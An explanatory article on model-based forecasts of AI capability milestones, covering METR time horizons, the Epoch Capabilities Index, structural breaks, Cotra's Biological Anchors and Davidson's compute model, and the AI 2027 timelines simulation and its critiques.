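# Model-based forecasts of AI capability milestones and structural breaks

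## How does a model turn measurements of AI into a dated forecast?

AI forecasters try to predict when AI will reach a milestone, meaning a defined level of capability, such as the ability to complete software tasks that take a skilled person a month. A usable definition specifies the tasks, the humans who serve as the comparison, and the success rate an AI system has to reach. "Human-level AI" is too vague to be a milestone in this sense, because two people can look at the same system and disagree about whether it has reached that level.

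In forecasting by expert judgement, an organiser collects dates or probabilities from researchers or practised forecasters, who each weigh the evidence privately. In trend extrapolation, the forecaster fits a curve to past measurements of capability and extends it to find when it crosses the milestone. In a simulation model, the forecaster writes down which quantities drive progress and gives each uncertain quantity a range. The forecaster then draws values from those ranges many thousands of times, computes an arrival date from each draw and reports the spread of dates.

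These categories overlap. Forecasters use judgement to choose the curve and the ranges, and many simulations are built around a fitted trend. Unlike an opinion, a written model lets a critic change one assumption, run it again and see how far the date moves.

### From human working time to a time horizon

Both kinds of model need a measure of capability that keeps rising for years. Ordinary benchmark scores don't, because they stop near 100%. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, proposed using the time horizon instead in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%.

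The researchers first timed people on tasks from a suite of 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. One of the longest, writing custom graphics-chip code to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies, takes about eight hours. Skilled professionals made over 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The researchers defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would the ordinary mean. For 21 tasks, they had no usable human times and estimated the length themselves.

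Next they ran each AI system about eight times on every task and marked each run as a pass or a fail. Longer tasks produce more failures, and a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, describes the decline:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the probability of success and t is the task's length in human time. The fit estimates h and β separately for each AI system. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer, and therefore how far the 80% horizon is below h. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was roughly a fifth as long as the 50% horizon.

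Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 320 minutes and an 80% horizon a fifth as long, at 64 minutes. The formula then gives a success rate of about 36% on tasks of 640 minutes and about 5% on tasks of 167 hours, a month of full-time work. For the system to reach a month-long 50% horizon, that 5% would have to rise to 50%. The 5% is an extrapolation, since METR's suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours.

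METR (2026), in a January note on the limits of the measure, explains that a time horizon is the amount of serial human labour an AI system can replace at a 50% success rate. People often take it for the length of time an AI can work unattended, but METR notes that the system usually works much faster than the human. The human used for comparison is closer to a new hire or a freelancer than to somebody who has known the codebase for years.

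In the last step, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each frontier system's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line by ordinary regression. A straight line on a logarithmic scale represents exponential growth, and its slope gives the time the horizon takes to double. For systems released between 2019 and early 2025, they estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They trusted this slope more than any single system's horizon because unusually easy tasks in the suite would make every system's horizon too long, which would raise the whole line but have little effect on its slope.

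The choice of a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which represents exponential growth, is based on how it fits the data. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that an exponential fitted the data to March 2025 much better than linear growth or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. An S-curve is harder to rule out. Its early part looks just like an exponential, so small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where it levels off.

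### The dating formula

Once there is a doubling time, the forecast is one line of algebra. Suppose the horizon today is H, the target is H*, and the horizon doubles every D days. After n doublings it stands at H × 2^n. Setting this equal to H* and solving gives n = log₂(H*/H), the number of doublings still to come, and each of them takes D days:

date = start date + doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

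A worked example can use the horizons that METR (2026) re-estimated in January on a larger suite of 228 tasks, under the name Time Horizon 1.1. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. The target is a work month of 167 hours, as in Kwa and colleagues' forecast. They chose a month because an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people given that long for a task would already exceed human performance at things like writing large applications, and because a month is about when a new employee starts to be useful.

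A work month is 10,020 minutes, or 31.3 times 320 minutes. Since log₂(31.3) is 4.97, the target is just under five doublings away. The time needed to reach it is 4.97 times the doubling time, and METR's table lists more than one doubling time, depending on where the fit begins.

| Fit begins | Doubling time | Wait for 4.97 doublings | Date of the work-month milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 440 days | February 2027 |
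| 2023 | 130.8 days | 650 days | September 2027 |
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 976 days | July 2028 |

Every row uses the same starting system, target and formula, yet the dates span nearly a year and a half, almost entirely because the fits start in different years. The fits from 2023 and 2024 differ only in the period chosen. The fit from 2019 also relies on old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR carried over instead of re-measuring them on the new suite. That probably matters little here, since the old suite alone gave 195.8 days for the same period.

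The formula doesn't help with choosing the window. A long window includes more systems but requires assuming that whatever drove progress in 2019 still drives it now. Shortening the window removes that assumption but leaves fewer data points. Kwa and colleagues put little confidence in their fit for 2024 and early 2025 because it was based on seven frontier systems, and METR's January table gives no interval for the 88.6-day figure. Statistical tests are needed to assess whether the pace really changed in 2024.

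Errors in the measured horizon have a limited effect on the forecast date because the date depends on the horizon's logarithm. If the true horizon is half the measured one, the milestone arrives one doubling time later. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, and METR's January note leaves open whether the true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. With a doubling time of 130.8 days, the full interval spreads the date only from April 2027 to January 2028. The wait is proportional to the doubling time, so a modest error in the doubling time can shift the date about as much as a large error in the horizon. METR's interval for the doubling time, 107 to 161 days, spreads the date from May 2027 to February 2028.

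The table also predates a correction. METR (2026) reported in March that a penalty term in its software had made the logistic curves too shallow, and that removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. If Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20%, it would be 256 minutes and the target would be about a third of a doubling further away, adding four to nine weeks depending on the row. Older systems' horizons changed less, so the corrected trend should also be slightly flatter, which would push the dates later still.

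By the same arithmetic, the forecast date depends heavily on how the milestone is worded. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% means the 50% horizon must be about five times longer, which takes 2.3 more doublings. That adds seven months on the fastest trend in the table and fifteen on the slowest. The kind of work matters even more. METR's January note puts horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. If the computer-use horizons also doubled every 130.8 days, they would trail the software horizons by roughly two years.

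The date also depends on where the extrapolation starts. The worked example starts from the latest system, whereas Kwa and colleagues read the crossing date off the fitted line. When the latest system sits above the line, as OpenAI's o3 did in their data, starting from the system gives an earlier date. Their central estimate for the work month was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They obtained the interval by varying the tasks, runs, systems and fitting choices thousands of times. They said it left out most of their uncertainty, because the trend might change and success on tidy test tasks might not carry over to real work.

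Other researchers have since used the same procedure. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an economics paper on coding agents, extends trends fitted from 2019 and from 2023 to time horizons of 8 hours (a workday), 40 hours (a workweek), 167 hours (a work month) and 2,000 hours (a work year). It also presents the resulting dates as conditional on the fitted trend continuing. Its uncertainty bands come from resampling only the AI systems, so they don't account for METR's particular choice of tasks. Two published intervals for the same milestone can therefore differ in width merely because they come from resampling different things.

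### One score from many benchmarks

Time horizons depend on a single suite of tasks, and timing humans on those tasks is expensive. The other main measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), uses dozens of existing benchmarks to estimate a single score for each AI system. It comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method.

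AI systems are hard to compare because few have taken the same tests. Older systems never faced the newest benchmarks, and the newest systems are rarely run on tests they would find easy. Item response theory, the branch of statistics that deals with a similar problem in exams, is used to estimate the ability of pupils and the difficulty of papers together. Pupils are rated as more able if they do well on papers that most others fail, and papers are rated as harder if able pupils do badly on them. If enough pupils have taken enough of the same papers, both pupils and papers can be placed on one scale.

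Ho and colleagues write the relationship as

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty (not, here, a doubling time) and σ is the same S-shaped function as before. When capability equals difficulty the expected score is 50%. The slope α describes how widely the difficulty of the questions varies within one benchmark. They fitted all these numbers at once, by least squares, to 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks.

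The scale has no natural zero or unit. For example, adding a constant to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Giving WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 fixes the scale. GPT-4 is then at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The published ECI uses the same approach with rescaled numbers.

Neither release dates nor training computation enter the fit. Even so, when Ho and colleagues plotted the best score against time they found a roughly straight line, rising 0.55 units a year with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. The dating formula becomes even simpler, because growth is linear on this scale and no logarithm is needed:

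date = start date + (target score − current score) / annual gain

Another improvement as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which was 1.05 units, should take about 1.9 years, or between 1.6 and 2.3 years across the interval. The ECI is limited as a basis for milestones because the index alone doesn't show what a system at 3.70 would be able to do. Ho and colleagues tried to address this by translating scores into time horizons. Among systems with both measurements, capability predicted the logarithm of the horizon well (an R² of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit). By their conversion, a year's gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by 7.6, or a doubling about every four months, though their main text rounds this to five. Extended to October 2028, the trend gives a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call the forecast naive, and the more than tenfold range of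 the interval supports that description.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) treats METR's method as item response theory that also ties ability to human time, an outside scale anyone can understand. The ECI has no such scale, which lets it include almost any benchmark.

Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's 228 tasks and found a drawback to anchoring difficulty to human time. Instead of assuming that every doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty, they let the data determine how difficulty for AI rises with human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere it rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

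They accept that horizons have grown exponentially. But the dating formula treats all doublings as equally hard, and METR's fit from 2023 onward includes both GPT-4, with a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 60 minutes. Systems passed through the easier doublings during that period, so the fitted trend may be too steep for later ones. Doublings beyond 30 minutes look ordinary in difficulty as far as the tasks reach, but only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more. None takes over 30 hours, so the data don't cover the last two and a half doublings before 167 hours.

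### Structural breaks

Every forecast described so far assumes that the process behind the measurements stays the same. A structural break is a lasting change in that process, so a single lucky or unlucky release does not count. A model fitted to data from before the break does not account for it. Breaks in the pace of AI progress can be a jump in level or a change in slope, and a change in how AI is measured can look like either.

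A jump in level moves the series up or down once, after which it continues at the old pace. If a new training technique suddenly made horizons four times longer, that would be two doublings. With a doubling time of 130.8 days, every later milestone would arrive nearly nine months sooner, whether it was one year away or ten.

A change in slope changes the doubling time, so it moves the forecast date more for more distant milestones. Moving from 130.8 days to 88.6 shortens each doubling by 42 days. This brings the forecast for a work month forward by seven months. For a work year of 2,000 hours, which is 8.6 doublings from 320 minutes, it brings the forecast forward by a year. Extrapolating a temporary speedup makes a forecast too early by as much as ignoring a lasting one makes it too late.

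Changing how AI systems are measured changes the results even when the systems stay the same. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

These cases are hard to tell apart with only a dozen data points. A jump in the middle of a short series steepens the fitted line, so a regression gives a steeper slope even when the underlying pace hasn't changed. The result also depends on which systems are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a 2026 blog post, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that the publicly released systems alone could be read as showing a single jump, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. He argues that this reading fails once the company's unreleased systems are added,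 and that the pace itself has increased.

The work-month milestone is also hard to measure. METR warns on its measurements page that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its January test suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and the milestone is ten times that. A system could have passed it without the suite showing it. METR has since published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

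### What a simulation adds

Trend extrapolation holds the doubling time constant until the milestone, but there are decent reasons to expect it to change. Kwa and colleagues thought that AI systems that help with AI research would probably speed up the trend, and that limits on the growth of computing power could slow it down. They also pointed out that an artificial general intelligence could have an infinite time horizon. A trend that reaches infinity by any finite date must be superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before.

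Even small changes in the doubling time can shift a forecast by months over five doublings. If the horizon starts at 320 minutes and doubles every 130.8 days, it reaches one work month in September 2027. If each doubling after the first instead takes 10% less time than the one before, the date moves to May 2027, and if each takes 10% more, it moves to January 2028. The difference is larger over longer periods. With the 10% reduction, the horizon becomes infinite after about three and a half years, because infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the length of the first, while with the 10% increase it keeps growing but never becomes infinite.

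A simulation model can treat the change in doubling time as an uncertain input instead of assuming a single value. The current horizon, the present doubling time and the horizon the milestone requires are also uncertain inputs. The model can also include a feedback loop in which more capable AI speeds up the research that produces its successors. Each draw of the inputs gives one date, and thousands of draws give a distribution of dates. The best-known example comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. According to METR's progress report for February 2026, a METR researcher has also published a simplified version of the group's model.

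The distribution is only as informative as the input ranges. METR's January note highlights one input of the AI Futures model, the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor", which controls how superexponential the growth is. Varying it can move the arrival of the first Automated Coder, the project's name for AI that automates coding, from 2028 to 2050. Very little data exists on what its value should be, so much of the spread in the simulated dates must come from the modeller's judgement.

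## How well did the compute-based forecasts of the early 2020s hold up?

In 2020, forecasters had no measure of capability that rose steadily over many years, so the leading simulation models instead estimated how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently capable AI system, and in which year a developer could afford that much. The most influential was Biological Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra released in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving.

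Cotra's milestone was transformative AI, meaning an AI system whose many running copies would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Her forecasting model estimates the year in which the computation to train such a system becomes affordable, and she used that year as a guide to when the system would exist.

### Biological Anchors as a calculation

Computation is measured in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. Training GPT-3, the most advanced system of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. Cotra had no transformative system to measure, so she took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and estimated how much computation went into producing a brain. The estimate depends on what counts as the brain's training, and Epoch AI's 2022 summary of her report lists six answers, which Cotra called anchors.

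| Anchor | What stands in for training | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-like network, feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like speed, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
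| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra assigned the last 10% of probability to all six anchors being far too low. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as fast as a nematode worm.

The three neural-network anchors receive most of the forecast's weight. To calculate each one, Cotra multiplied the brain's computation per second of experience by the number of data points that a network of that size needs, which she took from measured scaling laws, and by the seconds of experience in each data point. She called this last factor the effective horizon length, meaning how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the system made it better or worse. It is a different quantity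 from METR's time horizon. The effective horizon length could be anything from one second to a billion seconds, and Cotra named it as her largest source of uncertainty.

The other half of the model projects what a developer can afford. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) lists Cotra's assumptions. Cotra assumed a $1 billion training run in 2025, with spending then doubling every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The model also assumes that the computation a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, and that better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor.

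The model multiplies spending, computation per dollar and algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute for each year. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of the distribution of compute requirements that lies below that year's effective compute. Cotra's best-guess inputs gave probabilities of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median fell in the early 2050s, and she rounded it to 2050.

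### Davidson's feedback loop

In Biological Anchors, the growth rates don't depend on what AI can do. Tom Davidson, who also worked for Open Philanthropy, added this dependence in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). In his model, AI takes over a growing share of hardware and software research tasks, so growth in effective compute speeds up further growth. The AI 2027 simulation later used a similar feedback loop.

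Davidson estimated that AI able to automate every cognitive task would need about 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to automate 20% of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. In his model, effective compute initially grew about 2.5x a year. A 10,000-fold increase would take ten years at that pace, but his median estimate was three years. Most of the difference comes from automated research and the surge of investment he expected once companies saw what AI could earn.

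Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) reports that accounting for automated research moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Automated research can't explain why AI has outpaced Cotra's forecast, because Alexander judged that it had barely begun to have effects. The explanation has to lie in the ordinary growth rates.

### The growth rates against the measurements

In 2025 John Crox published a report card on Davidson's model, using Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025, and Alexander applied it to Cotra's model as well. According to Epoch's figures, effective compute grew 10.7x a year. Developers used 3.6x more real computation each year, and better algorithms made each unit of it go 3.0x further. (The rounded factors multiply to 10.8.)

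| Yearly multiple | Cotra, from 2025 on | Epoch's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Real compute | 1.87x | 3.6x |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Effective compute | 2.4x | 10.7x |

Cotra's doubling times imply that training compute grows 1.87x a year, with spending growing 1.41x, computation per dollar growing 1.32x, and training runs staying the same length. She estimated algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, while the actual rate was about 200%. Davidson's estimate was similarly low. Alexander concluded that both forecasters came close on spending and hardware prices, left out training-run length, and were badly wrong only on algorithms.

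Alexander's verdict on spending looks fair for the early 2020s. The table seems to contradict him, since real compute also falls short by nearly half, but its two columns cover different periods. Cotra expected spending to grow rapidly until 2025 and more slowly afterwards. She thought a $20 million training run quite likely by the end of 2020, and going from there to $1 billion in 2025 means spending growing about 2.2x a year. With cheaper hardware, compute would grow 2.9x a year, which is much closer to 3.6x. Alexander's verdict doesn't cover the slower growth that Cotra projected for the years since.

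A forecaster can also get a growth rate right but start from the wrong level, as Cotra did with hardware prices before correcting her estimate in 2022. Hadshar recounts that Cotra's original estimate used an older chip when its successor was two to three times as powerful. It also used public rental prices, although large companies pay two to three times less, and assumed that developers get a third of a chip's theoretical speed, although they had reached about half. Together these corrections raise the computation per dollar by a factor of 6 to 13. At growth of 2.4x a year, a tenfold error in the starting level moves the forecast date by 2.6 years.

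Cotra may have set her starting level for spending too high. In 2023, Epoch estimated that the most expensive training run to date had cost less than $100 million, and Cotra had become less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on one run by 2025.

Training-run length, the missing input, can raise growth only for a while. Epoch AI has estimated how long a run can usefully last from its opportunity cost: a developer who starts today is stuck with today's chips and algorithms, while one who waits gets better ones. Suppose the effective compute a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g. A run that starts at time s and must end at time T then delivers an amount proportional to

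e^(g × s) × (T − s)

which is largest when the run lasts 1/g years. With hardware improving 1.32x a year and algorithms 3.0x, that is just under nine months. With Cotra's 1.3x for algorithms it would be 22 months. Once runs reach the best length, developers have no reason to extend them, and whatever longer runs contributed to the 3.6x disappears.

### What the wrong input does to the date

At constant growth, the dating formula for time horizons also works for a gap in effective compute, with a yearly multiple in place of the doubling time:

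years = log(gap) / log(yearly multiple)

Suppose the gap at the start of 2025 is a factor of ten million, which is roughly the ratio of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor to the compute in a $1 billion training run at her revised hardware price.

| Real compute | Algorithms | Years to close the gap | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.87x | 1.3x | 18.2 | 2043 |
| 1.87x | 3.0x | 9.4 | 2034 |
| 3.6x | 1.3x | 10.4 | 2035 |
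| 3.6x | 3.0x | 6.8 | 2031 |

The effect of an error in one input depends on the values of the others. Correcting only the algorithmic progress input brings the forecast date forward by nine years. If real compute is already growing 3.6x a year, the same correction brings the date forward by less than four years, because the forecast wait is already shorter.

Crox ran a fuller version of this test. Davidson's online model predicted full automation of the economy around 2040, and substituting Epoch's growth rates moved the date to late 2034. Crox then cut the training requirement nearly ten-thousandfold because he judged that the systems of late 2024 could already automate 1% to 10% of AI research tasks. That brought the date to about 2030. Unlike the first change, which used measured quantities, the second relied on his judgment of how useful existing systems were, and it moved the date nearly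 as far.

Other forecasters' inputs can instead make the forecast later. Hadshar ran Cotra's model with the median answers given in 2022 by superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The median date moved from 2050 to about 2090. The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, with the computation required halving every 1.6 years, but they expected spending to double only every 8.4 years. Spending affected the result more than any other input in the comparison.

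### Why the estimate of algorithmic progress was too low

Cotra wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends", less than for any other major component of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They took six image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it matched AlexNet, the best system of 2012. The 2019 system needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, equivalent to halving the requirement every 16 months.

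The study's 16-month halving time means growth of 1.68x a year, which is faster than Cotra assumed. She deliberately chose a slower rate because image recognition is a narrow problem with a clear score that many researchers can work on directly, whereas nobody can directly optimise the cost of training a transformative system that doesn't yet exist. Such a system might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounts for about a third of the gap between 1.3x and 3.0x, and the difference between the study's 1.68x and 3.0x accounts for the rest.

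Her argument was reasonable, but she corrected in the wrong direction. Alexander cites later research that found the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies by an order of magnitude with the task's difficulty. Matching AlexNet was an easy task for which researchers had already found most of the simple efficiency gains, while more remained to be found at the frontier.

How much compute an algorithmic improvement saves also depends on the size of the training run. Epoch AI credits the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, with a 10x to 50x saving in large runs, and notes that some improvements do nothing for small runs or even make them worse. Hernandez and Brown held performance at the 2012 level, so the runs they compared got smaller over time, and their study would tend to miss savings that only appear in large runs.

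Cotra had little other evidence. The only other systematic study she knew of, by Katja Grace in 2013, mostly predated deep learning. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who knew that study, summarised its results for her as halving times of 13 to 36 months, or 1.3x to 1.9x a year. Even the fastest is well below 3.0x a year. Cotra also warned that her adjustment left enormous room for judgement and that some readers would want to adjust in the opposite direction.

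Estimates of algorithmic progress rose once researchers studied newer systems. In December 2022 Epoch estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 0.75 years, a gain of 2.5x a year. The report card uses 3.0x. In the worked example, where real compute grows 3.6x a year, using 3.0x instead of 2.5x moves the crossing about six months earlier. If the true rate were 10x, the crossing would come in 2029 instead of 2031.

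A single multiplier may also not be able to describe algorithmic progress. For example, Epoch rates the saving in training computation from multi-query attention, a technique from 2019, at 1x, meaning no saving. But according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the technique cut memory demands enough to make long context windows practical, so language models could take in far more text at once. It also reduced performance, but later refinements recovered most of that loss. A forecaster who counts only savings in training computation would record no progress here, even though systems became able to do things they couldn't do before.

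### What can be graded so far

Transformative AI has not arrived, so it is too early to tell whether Cotra's date is right. Alexander calls her conclusion twenty years too late based on current forecasts, which he says run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Those forecasts could also be wrong. Cotra had already moved her median to 2040 in 2022.

The training requirement has had only a weak test. If effective compute has grown 10.7x a year since GPT-3, it passed the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸ FLOP in 2025, and no transformative system followed. This counts only slightly against the lifetime anchor, which Cotra trusted least, because her estimate for each anchor spans several orders of magnitude. At the same pace, effective compute would pass the next median, for the short-horizon network, in about 2029. That anchor has three times the weight of the lifetime anchor.

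A date near 2050 also remains possible under the model. If growth in effective compute dropped to Cotra's 2.4x a year at the start of 2026, effective compute would reach the medium-horizon figure in about 2041 and the long-horizon figure in about 2047. If growth continued at 10.7x a year, it would reach them in 2031 and 2034. The arrival of transformative AI in 2029 would not refute the forecast, because Cotra gave it about an 8% chance of arriving before 2030 and a single event can't show whether that probability was too low.

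Some of the model's defenders valued it for setting limits on when transformative AI might come, rather than for predicting a precise date. Holden Karnofsky made this argument in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Epoch AI suggested reading the result as a soft upper bound, because training one enormous model is a brute-force route and researchers may find one that needs less compute. Nothing measured since 2020 contradicts 2050 as an upper bound, but the bound is very loose because effective compute is growing more than four times as fast as Cotra projected for the years after 2025.

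## How does the AI 2027 timelines simulation work, and is its structure sound?

Biological Anchors used the human brain to estimate how much compute a transformative system would need. By 2025, forecasters could start from measured AI capabilities instead. The best-known forecast of this kind is the simulation behind *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The AI Futures Project published the story and the simulation together in April 2025.

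The simulation in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses two methods to estimate when a company will first have a superhuman coder internally. A superhuman coder is an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and cheaper. Using 5% of its compute, the company must be able to run 30 times as many copies of the system as it has research engineers, with each copy finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best of those engineers.

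### Extending the time-horizon trend

The first method applies the dating formula for time horizons to uncertain inputs, starting from the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's best system at the time.

| Input | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon at the start | 15 minutes | fixed |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs, Lifland | 10 work years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs, Jurkovic | 1.5 work months | 16 hours to 2 work years |
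| First doubling time | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
| Lead of internal systems over public ones (subtracted) | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |

Lifland's requirement of ten years is much longer than Jurkovic's six weeks. He thought six months would be enough if the tasks were real work and the best humans set the times. He raised this to ten years on METR's scale because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and METR timed people who didn't know the code. The doubling time is a compromise between the 7 months METR found for 2019 to 2025 and the 3.5 months it found from 2024 on.

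The shape of the trend also varies between runs. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential and 10% to subexponential, while Jurkovic gave 50%, 40% and 10%. In a superexponential run each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and in a subexponential run it takes 10% more.

### Why the superexponential curve ends on a fixed date

Suppose the first doubling takes time D and each later one takes a fraction r less than its predecessor. The time needed for n doublings is a geometric series:

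T(n) = D + D(1 − r) + D(1 − r)² + … + D(1 − r)^(n−1) = (D/r) × (1 − (1 − r)^n)

As n grows, (1 − r)^n shrinks towards zero and T(n) approaches D/r. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so the horizon becomes infinite at the end of it. With D at 4.5 months and r at 0.1, this happens 45 months after April 2025, in January 2029, before allowing for any speed-up from AI-assisted research. Across the 80% range for D, it happens after 25 to 90 months.

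The starting horizon and the target affect only n, not D/r. After ten doublings, about two-thirds of the 45 months have passed. The table below gives the wait under each curve, assuming a 2,000-hour work year.

| Start | Target | Doublings | Superexponential | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 work months | 9.9 | 29 months | 45 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 work years | 16.3 | 37 months | 73 months |
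| 15 minutes | 1,200 work years | 23.2 | 41 months | 104 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 work years | 52.1 | 45 months | 234 months |

The last row is based on an experiment described in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025) by titotal, a pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist who went through the simulation's code. A Reddit user had lowered the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds and still got a most likely arrival date in mid-2026. The median moved to 2035, presumably because about half the runs aren't superexponential. In the superexponential runs, making the starting horizon 60 billion times shorter delays arrival by eight months.

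The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in late 2025, accepts the algebra but rejects the experiment. It argues that if doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a system with a 15-nanosecond horizon is much further back on the same curve, where doublings take longer. Lowering the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling. With the model's numbers, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years, and the horizon would become infinite after more than 160 years.

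That is a good answer to the nanosecond test, but it doesn't address the horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged that they did not know this horizon. Their medians differ by a factor of about 80, and Lifland's range runs from a month to 1,200 years. Raising the required horizon from Jurkovic's median to the top of Lifland's range delays the forecast date by five years under exponential growth, but by only one year under the superexponential curve. The superexponential curve therefore removes from the forecast date most of the uncertainty that the forecasters had deliberately included.

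The rest depends on D and r. For Lifland's ten-year target, the wait is 51 months if r is 5% and 28 months if r is 15%. The April version fixed r at 10% in every superexponential run, and titotal was right to find this strange, since r is one of the most influential numbers in the model. Lifland added uncertainty about r in a revision dated May 2025.

### Is there a reason to expect that curve?

The April write-up offered a few short arguments for superexponential growth. One was that, for humans, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. Another was the faster doubling since 2024. The third, in a footnote, was that AI companies had been releasing their systems sooner after training them, which supposedly made the trend even steeper.

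titotal showed that the footnote got the direction of the effect wrong. If GPT-4 was held for seven months before release and newer systems are held for one, the older systems existed earlier than their release dates suggest, and true progress was slower than it looks on a graph of release dates. Lifland agreed and withdrew the argument.

Titotal doubted that the claim about the difficulty of long tasks holds even for people. An amateur with tutorials can often finish a week-long job, while a year-long one takes someone with years of experience. Language models learn from examples, and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

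The AI Futures Project conceded that its case for superexponential growth had been underdeveloped, but said it should have given such growth more weight than 45%. It now relies mainly on two arguments. The first is Kwa and colleagues' point that an artificial general intelligence could have an infinite horizon, which no exponential trend reaches. In April the forecasters had mentioned this argument only with heavy qualifications. The second is that very long tasks depend on planning, splitting up work and noticing mistakes, and these skills carry over between long tasks better than specialised knowledge does. An AI that acquires them should therefore become able to do many long tasks at around the same time.

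Whether the horizon ever becomes infinite depends partly on what it measures. If task length stands for intrinsic difficulty, some task will always be too hard, so the horizon stays finite. The AI Futures Project defines length relative to humans, so an AI only needs to succeed often enough on everything humans can do. It also gives the AI more time and compute for longer tasks, in proportion to what humans would use. The success rate could then level off above 80%, or even rise with task length, and either would make the 80% horizon infinite. The project also allows that success could fall below 80% at some enormous length, which would keep the horizon finite.

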